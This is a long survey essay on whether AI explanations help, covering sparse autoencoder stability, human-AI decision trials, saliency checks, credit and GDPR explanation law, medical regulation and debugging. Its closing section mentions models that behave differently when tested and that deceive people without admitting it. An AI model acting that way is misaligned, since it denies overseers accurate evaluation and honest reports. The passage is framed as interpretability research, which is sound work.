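a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.71, 0.71), d = (0.71, −0.71)

The activations (2, 1) equal both 2a + b and 2.12c + 0.71d, where a, b, c and d are the directions of four latents. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activations exactly, so one training run could represent a text with a and b and another could represent it with c and d. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that is just as accurate but activates different latents. They also prove that the directions and the codes become nearly identifiable if the reconstruction is good enough, the latents active together have nearly perpendicular directions, and the data contain enough different combinations of latents.

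They tried to meet these conditions with several changes to a standard TopK SAE and trained each version repeatedly on a small language model, Pythia-160M. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
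| With negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each code has 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs of the standard version typically share about 23 of them. Allowing negative values raises this to about 31 but makes reconstruction slightly worse. The version with the most powerful encoder reconstructs best but is the least stable. On artificial data, this version was almost perfectly stable, with an overlap of up to 0.997, so stability on artificial data is a poor predictor of stability on real models.

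Someone who finds a surprising concept with an SAE can train a second SAE and check whether the concept reappears. If it does, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run, though both runs could produce the same error. If it doesn't, the concept may still be real, because the model may represent more concepts than the SAE has latents, and each run may recover a different subset.

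## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation improves a decision only if someone can act on it. This applies to heat maps, lists of important inputs, written reasons and concepts found with sparse autoencoders, even if those concepts are real. Doctors, judges and loan officers usually make the final decision themselves, and supporters of explanations hope that seeing a model's reasons will help them tell when to follow or overrule its advice.

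### The standard experiment

Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving the same cases to people who decide alone, people who see a model's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two groups, because the advice by itself may account for all of the improvement over deciding alone.

Besides accuracy, researchers measure reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of a model's wrong recommendations that a person follows. Underreliance is the share of its correct recommendations that the person rejects. Reliance is appropriate to the extent that both are low.

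For a question with two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where a is the model's accuracy, u is underreliance and o is overreliance. Suppose an explanation contains no useful information and simply makes people more willing to follow any advice, so that u falls by d and o rises by d. Accuracy then changes by

d × a − d × (1 − a) = d × (2a − 1)

Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad. If a model choosing between two options is right 84% of the time, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 3.4 points. Someone who follows every recommendation is only as accurate as the model, so people have to reject some of its wrong advice to do better.

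### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier studies that found explanations helpful had mostly used models much more accurate than the participants. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people who saw the model's advice with explanations 74.6%. Anything that made these participants follow the model more often would probably have improved their accuracy, and letting the model decide alone would have been more accurate still.

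Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who received the model's advice saw how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for an answer to the logic question. On the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying a model that was right 84% of the time.

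On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind its recommendation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing advice and confidence on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Average accuracy can hide a substantial increase in overreliance because the model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 would cancel a loss of about five points on the 8.

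The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the model had low confidence. People then followed its low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The model was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews in each set on which its confidence was lowest, so distrusting its advice in general would have done harm.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations improved their accuracy. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those shown passages highlighted by an expert found the model's assistance helpful, compared with 57% of those shown only the model's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

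### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Doctors might be better than online workers at noticing a bad reason for a prediction. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a 2023 trial in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. Each saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older.

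Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model relied on. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

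The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't rule out that the heat maps prevented more than half of the harm. But even with them, clinicians did much worse than they had without any model. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means. For example, a highlighted patch of bone is a warning only if the clinician realises that the model may be using it to estimate the patient's age.

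A smaller experiment with specialists had a similar result. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without assistance, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

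### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Differences are measured in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the model did not significantly change either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention.

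The relative skill of people and models mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people judging fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate, the model was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% and the model 73%, but together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the model.

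Vaccaro and colleagues' finding on explanations is less decisive than it sounds, because the experiments they compared also differed in their tasks, participants and models. They say they had too few studies to detect whether explanations help with some kinds of model and harm with others.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles, with 7,706 participants, that compares explained advice with advice alone. Adding explanations improved performance only slightly on average, and it made no significant difference whether they listed important inputs, showed similar examples or described changes that would alter the output. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average gain may be even smaller.

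A newer analysis seems to point the other way. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People using generative AI improved more over working alone when the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But because the baseline is people working alone, the improvement could come from following a good model more often. The analysis is also exploratory and doesn't correct for its many comparisons, and the researchers warn that it doesn't establish causes. They checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

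### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional model. They varied whether each answer was correct, gave supporting details, and linked to sources. Supporting details made people more likely to rely on both correct and incorrect answers. Links increased reliance on correct answers less than details did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

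People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, which is a small sample, but the result suggests that people read the explanations closely enough to notice some errors. They would not have this warning sign when the explanation for a wrong answer is fluent and consistent.

In *From Text to Trust*, people used a model's help to predict incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance on either task.

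*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent trial. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases after being randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

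| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning clearly did best, but GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so they received better advice. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the output was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. They note that this also removed the cases where the model's help made the most difference.

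Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

### Whether the explanation describes the model

Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's explanation is usually an argument that its answer is correct and need not reflect how the model arrived at it. Such an explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a link to a page that settles the question helps the reader whether or not the model used that page. In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, the weights described the model exactly but made people worse at correcting its largest error. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful,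 and researchers need to test faithfulness separately.

The best-known test is for saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reason that a network's weights contain what it has learned, so scrambling them should change any map that explains the network. This is obvious for a linear model, which is often explained by listing its weights. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with random values, either layer by layer until none of the original weights remained or in one layer at a time, and compared the new maps with the original ones.

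In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could not learn any real connection between the two. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains how such maps can still look convincing. For example, an edge detector will outline the objects in a picture regardless of what the network has learned.

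Some methods did better in later tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling a network's weights did change the maps if the method left the network's gradients unmodified. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, and guided backpropagation discards some of them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, even a random network's map may highlight it, because there is little else to highlight.

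The retest therefore used pictures made with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. So a method that fails the original test may fail only on a particular kind of image. Passing is also weak evidence that a method's maps are correct, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. For ordinary images, nobody knows what the correct map would be.

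### Better explanations and better tasks

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations on badly chosen tasks. Participants in a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues did complain that the explanations didn't seem to match the model's behaviour. But in the main study, highlighting chosen by an expert didn't significantly improve accuracy over automatic highlighting. The expert's highlighting was presumably easier to follow, though it described the review and not the model.

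*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) argues that we learn little about how experts use AI from studies in which online workers judge unfamiliar subjects. This is a fair criticism of many studies, but the Michigan clinicians and the neurosurgeons were experts, and heat maps did not significantly help them either. Badly chosen tasks can also make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but the participants saw only correct advice, so the study couldn't detect overreliance.

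Explanations have sometimes helped people reject wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues had participants judge book reviews with advice from a model. When the model was wrong, explaining its recommendation made participants about 5% more accurate than showing its confidence alone. Most people could recognise the model's mistakes on these reviews without help. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so seeing the model make obvious errors may have led them to distrust it.

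*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that explanations helped even people without medical training who were reading radiology reports. In some cases, the model and the people working alone were both wrong, but people answered correctly after seeing the explanation for the model's wrong answer. The explanation may have led them to reconsider their own reasoning. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) similarly cites evidence that explanations can help when they show how a model's reasoning differs from the user's. It also cites a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

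Explanations seem most useful when they make an answer easy to check. For example, a link to a list of host cities lets a user check in a minute whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. By contrast, a clinician given a heat map of a chest X-ray still has to judge whether the patient has pneumonia, and also has to interpret the map. This would explain why links reduced overreliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment while supporting details increased it. But the experiment varied whether people had links, not how long an answer took to check, so the importance of easy checking is an inference. Links also help only if people open them and the sources are accurate.

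## What lending, medicine, debugging and science require of an explanation

Someone answering a factual question benefits from an explanation that makes the answer easy to check. A refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused or how to get approved. Doctors, engineers and scientists have different questions, and an explanation that answers one question may be useless for the others.

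### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, so the lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation advises against listing more than four reasons. It also lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

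The Act covers only lenders. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires notices from employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who turns people down because of a consumer report (Federal Register notice, 2024).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces these rules, addressed opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, lenders can't excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In a second circular, the CFPB added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

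The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the CFPB's website. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or the regulation, neither of which exempts complicated models, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. But lenders no longer have current guidance from the agency on how this duty applies to such models, and applicants can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current view.

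### A worked refusal

Suppose a lender uses the model

score = 3 × income − 4 × missed payments

with annual income in units of €10,000, and approves anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments scores 12 − 8 = 4, so the lender refuses. The average applicant earns €50,000, has missed 0.5 payments and scores 15 − 2 = 13.

The refused applicant is 9 points below average. Income accounts for 3 × (5 − 4) = 3 of these points and missed payments for 4 × (2 − 0.5) = 6, so missed payments are the main reason. But the applicant can't undo these. They need 2 more points for approval, and every extra €10,000 of income adds 3, so about €6,700 more income would be enough. A notice that gave only the main reason would be accurate but would omit the one change the applicant can still make.

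The main reason also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with all applicants, as above, or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose people in the second group earn €50,000 on average and have missed two payments, which gives a score of 7. The refused applicant has also missed two, so income accounts for the whole difference of 3 points and becomes the main reason. Both calculations are correct and the model is fully readable, but an applicant who receives only the reason can't tell which comparison the lender made.

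The statement about €6,700 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their method searches for new inputs x′ that make the following quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

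Here f is the model, x is the applicant's actual data, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far the new data are from the old. Raising λ forces the output closer to y′. The search finds the smallest change that works, so the result depends on how d compares different kinds of changes.

In the example, one fewer missed payment would also have been enough. If d weights €10,000 of income the same as one missed payment, the income change has a size of 0.67 and the payment change a size of 1, so the method selects the income change. If d weights €5,000 the same as one missed payment, the income change has a size of 1.33, so the method selects the payment change, which is useless advice because the applicant can't undo a missed payment. Someone therefore has to specify which inputs the applicant can still change.

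A lender that can't read its own model can get several of these answers by running it again with altered inputs.

| Question | Answer | How to get it from an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| What counted most against the applicant, compared with the average? | Missed payments, with 6 of the 9 points | Replace each input in turn with the average value and see how far the score rises |
| Would one missed payment instead of two have been enough? | Yes, with a score of 8 | Run the model once with one missed payment |
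| How much more income would be enough? | About €6,700 | Raise the income until the decision changes |
| Has the applicant really missed two payments? | Depends on the records | Querying can't answer this |
| Would earning more make the applicant likelier to repay? | Depends on how borrowers behave | Querying can't answer this |

Replacing one input at a time works well here because the model adds the inputs' effects. Suppose an opaque model instead refused only people who both earned less than €45,000 and had missed more than one payment. Replacing either input with the average would lead to approval, so each would seem responsible for the entire refusal. The lender would have to list both reasons or choose a rule for dividing responsibility between them.

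An outsider who sees only approvals and refusals needs more queries. In the original example, replacing either input with its average leads to approval, so these two tests don't show which input mattered more. The outsider could also find the lowest income that the model accepts, which is about €46,700 with two missed payments and €33,300 with one. Each missed payment therefore raises the minimum income by about €13,300. The applicant's 1.5 extra missed payments raise it by €20,000, twice the €10,000 by which their income falls short of the average. With a nonlinear model, the increase per missed payment could be different for every applicant.

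A counterfactual can also go out of date. If the lender raises the pass mark from 6 to 7, an applicant who comes back with €6,700 more income will score 6 and be refused again. No explanation method can prevent this, but the lender could promise to honour the figure for a year.

A disentangled code might help if a lender's network took the text of people's bank transactions as input, but someone would first have to name the code's dimensions, because "dimension 14" is not a specific reason for denying a loan.

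### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law starts from the applicant's ability to challenge a decision. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weighting. The score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

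The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what CK should receive. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that CK could check its account.

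The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The judges suggested that the Vienna court hearing the case might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

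*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that an explanation made more complicated is still an explanation, though it may be harder to understand. Interpretation, in the paper's sense, means turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. On this view, a list of every calculation in a neural network would count as an explanation, but the Court requires something that CK can use.

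A company therefore can't satisfy the ruling just by choosing a readable model and sending people its weights. The ruling also effectively makes faithfulness a legal requirement, because the company must describe the procedure it actually applied and can't substitute a plausible story about a model that works differently.

Counterfactuals meet this requirement if the company obtains them by rerunning the real model, but they can still be selective. Suppose CK would have passed with either a higher income or a different address. If the company mentioned only income, its statement would be true, but she wouldn't learn that her address had counted against her, and she might want to challenge that. The Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, so a single convenient counterfactual probably isn't enough.

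Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria can't have a law that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The ruling also makes a false explanation easier to detect, since an authority with access to the model could run it on the person's data.

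The right applies only to solely automated decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lender whose staff genuinely weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* could cover some of those cases. It lets people ask for a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output, even if a person has the final say. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

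This right seems to be in force already, but it probably has little practical effect until late 2027. Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that lawmakers left that date unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026. But the final text of the amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit scoring and the other uses Article 86 covers, those rules start on 2 December 2027.

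Some lenders may avoid Article 86 for longer. Under the amended Act, high-risk systems already in use before the new date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its 2026 credit model could therefore argue that the article doesn't apply to it, though the GDPR would still apply if the decisions were solely automated.

### What regulators and clinicians want from a medical model

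A medical regulator must decide whether a model works well enough to sell, for which patients, and whether it will keep working. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. They recommend testing a model on data independent of its training data, measuring how well clinicians and the model perform together, telling users about known limitations, and monitoring the model after its release. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups of patients. A manufacturer can meet nearly all of these recommendations by testing the model, without being able to explain any individual output.

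American law rewards readability in one case. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, so its makers can avoid FDA review. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. A short list of rules for choosing a drug might qualify, but software that analyses medical images can't, even if it produces good heat maps. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute.

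This makes sense if the clinician can check the recommendation. But a clinician with a few minutes per patient may not notice a mistake like the asthma rule, so readable software can still need a trial.

The EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to tell users about accuracy and foreseeable risks, and to design the systems so that users can interpret the output appropriately. According to the law firm Cobalt (2026), these rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

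For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know how certain the model was and which of a patient's data had led to a prediction, so that they could compare this with their own judgement. In *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues asked pathologists what they would want to know before using a model to help diagnose prostate cancer. As well as the reasons for individual outputs, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and weaknesses and what its designers had intended it to do.

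These requests overlap with the regulators' requirements. A hospital can use test results to answer the questions about strengths, weaknesses and certainty. Only the request for the data behind a prediction requires an explanation of the individual output.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. When a heat map highlights part of a lung, the clinician still has to guess what the model responded to there, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, including at other hospitals, and warn against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults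 in a model and auditing it as a whole.

Their view of heat maps gained support from a later trial, in which the maps failed to protect 457 clinicians from biased advice. But a clinician can't tell from the overall results of a validation study how far to trust a particular output. Suppose, for example, that a model correctly flags 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't.

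| | Screening clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, out of 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 270 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 70 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has the disease | 16% | 79% |

A clinician who knows only that the model is 90% accurate could badly overestimate how likely a warning in the screening clinic is to be right. Neither a heat map nor a list of the model's weights would correct this mistake. The clinician needs to know how often warnings were right when the model was tested on patients like their own.

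Explanations of individual outputs seem most useful when clinicians have information about the inputs that the model lacks. Suppose a model warns of kidney injury mainly because of a high potassium reading. A doctor who knows that the blood sample was damaged, which can raise the reading, would have a good reason to repeat the test. A readable model would show how much the reading contributed. With an opaque model, the hospital could substitute a normal reading and see whether the warning disappears. This use is narrower than showing that the model reasons like a doctor, and it works only if the explanation accurately reflects how the model produced the warning.

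Erasmus and colleagues cite the view that medical AI must be explainable so that doctors can justify its decisions to patients. A patient who asks why they need an operation probably wants to know what the doctor thinks is wrong, how sure the doctor is and what would happen without the operation. The contribution of each pixel in a scan won't answer these questions. A model's test results help the doctor say how sure they are, but the doctor has to supply most of the rest.

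### Finding the cause of a failure

An engineer whose system has failed needs to know the cause and find a lasting fix. An explanation of the failed output may help find the cause. To confirm it, the engineer has to show that removing the suspected cause stops the failure and, if possible, that restoring it brings the failure back.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives a recent example. In August and September 2025, users complained that the company's Claude language models were giving worse answers. Engineers eventually found three faults in the systems that ran the models. One sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. Another sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

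The third fault affected how the system chose the next token. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the system then picks from the most probable ones. To save time, it used an approximate method to find them. Parts of the calculation also used different levels of numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most probable token. The problem appeared when the engineers removed an earlier workaround that had hidden it. Its effects also changed with apparently unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

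The engineers switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and made the precision more consistent. They also reversed the change that had caused the fault with foreign characters and added a test for unexpected characters to their release process.

In this case, the mistake happened after the model had calculated its probabilities. The learned weights were not at fault, so a perfectly disentangled representation would not have revealed the problem, and engineers using a saliency map to explain a stray Thai character might have looked in the wrong place. Anthropic reported that its usual evaluations also missed the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the engineers needed tests designed around the particular failure.

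Other faults come from what a model has learned, and inspecting its internals can then save time. It did for Smith and colleagues, who found a flaw in their data through a latent for question marks. To check the fix, an engineer could test a retrained probe on harmful questions and harmless statements.

Rare failures make it hard to know whether a fix has worked. If a fault spoils one answer in 1,000, an engineer who changes something irrelevant and then tries 100 requests has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. After 3,000 requests, that chance falls to about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An engineer who understands the cause can test the fix with fewer requests by constructing ones that trigger the fault nearly every time.

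### Turning a model's output into a scientific claim

Scientists usually care about a model because of what it may reveal about the world, so they need claims that survive a test that doesn't depend on the model. Even a completely faithful explanation of the model doesn't provide this, because the model may be wrong. For example, a faithful explanation of the X-ray classifiers that relied on text markers would have described the hospitals' labelling habits rather than Covid-19.

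Catacutan and colleagues (2025) describe a successful case in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*. They had found a compound, enterololin, that acts against a group of bacteria including *E. coli*. To learn how it worked, they used DiffDock, a neural network that predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. Its predictions suggested that enterololin interferes with LolCDE, a group of proteins that helps move fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane.

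The researchers then tested this prediction in the laboratory by growing bacteria until some became resistant to enterololin. Most of the mutations responsible were in the genes for two of the proteins in LolCDE. The bacteria would have acquired these mutations whatever DiffDock had predicted, so they are strong independent evidence for its prediction.

The researchers didn't need to explain why DiffDock made its prediction. The prediction saved them time by narrowing their search, and the evidence for the mechanism came from mutations in the bacteria. If those mutations had been in unrelated genes, the claim would have failed, even with a convincing explanation of the prediction.

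A scientific claim can also come from the explanation itself. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues trained networks to predict which compounds would kill bacteria, then searched for the parts of each molecule that accounted for a high prediction. They used these parts to identify possible new classes of antibiotic. When they tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, those from the proposed classes were more likely to work against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Compounds from one class also reduced infections in mice.

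The explanation was useful here because it showed chemists what the high-scoring molecules had in common, which a list of those molecules would not have done. But the laboratory tests supported a claim about chemistry, not about the networks. The explanation might have misdescribed how the networks made their predictions and still have led to a good antibiotic. A scientist can therefore accept an unfaithful explanation if its suggestions hold up in testing, but a lender that gives CK an unfaithful explanation has broken the law.

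Disentangled codes can supply hypotheses in the same way. One gene that DisCoVR linked to interferon is ISG15, whose name is short for "interferon-stimulated gene 15". Recovering a known link is a useful check on the method, but biologists would need a new experiment before they believed a link to a gene not already connected with interferon.

### The needs compared

| Who asks, and what | What would count as an answer | Readable model | Disentangled code | Post-hoc explanation | Test |
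|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant: why did you refuse me? | The main reasons the lender actually applied | Yes, once the lender chooses a comparison | Only if its parts have names | Yes, if faithful | Partly, by changing inputs and rerunning the model |
| Refused applicant: what can I change? | A possible change that would lead to approval | Yes | Rarely needed | Yes, a counterfactual | Yes, by rerunning the model |
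| Medical regulator: does it work, and for whom? | Results on independent data, known limits and monitoring | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Yes |
| Clinician: should I follow it for this patient? | The chance that the output is right, and any input known to be wrong | Shows the inputs' contributions | Little evidence so far | May reveal a bad input | Gives the chance, if the test patients were similar |
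| Engineer: what caused this failure? | A change that stops it and keeps it from returning | Can suggest a cause | Can suggest a cause | Can suggest a cause | Confirms the cause and the fix |
| Scientist: is this true of the world? | A prediction that holds in an independent experiment | Can suggest a claim | Can suggest a claim | Can suggest a claim | Yes, if independent of the model |

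## Whether understanding should be pursued without a named use

Many researchers study neural networks without a specific use in mind. They want to find out how the networks work and hope the knowledge will prove useful later, whereas rejected applicants, doctors and engineers can usually say what they want an explanation for. This is especially common in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six approaches, including these two.

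### The pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they explained why they had stopped. Their priority is to make sure the arrival of very capable AI goes well, and they want their research to be useful within about ten years. Like Krishnan, they think people should start from the problem they want to solve and stay open about the method.

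They recommend that researchers first choose a goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Nobody can experiment on future models, so researchers also need a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that indicates progress towards the goal. Here, they could take a model that already behaves differently in tests and try to remove the difference. They should begin with the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering the model or training a probe, and develop new ones only if these fail.

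A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every model that deceives people without admitting it. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking whether success on the task would convince them they were closer to the goal.

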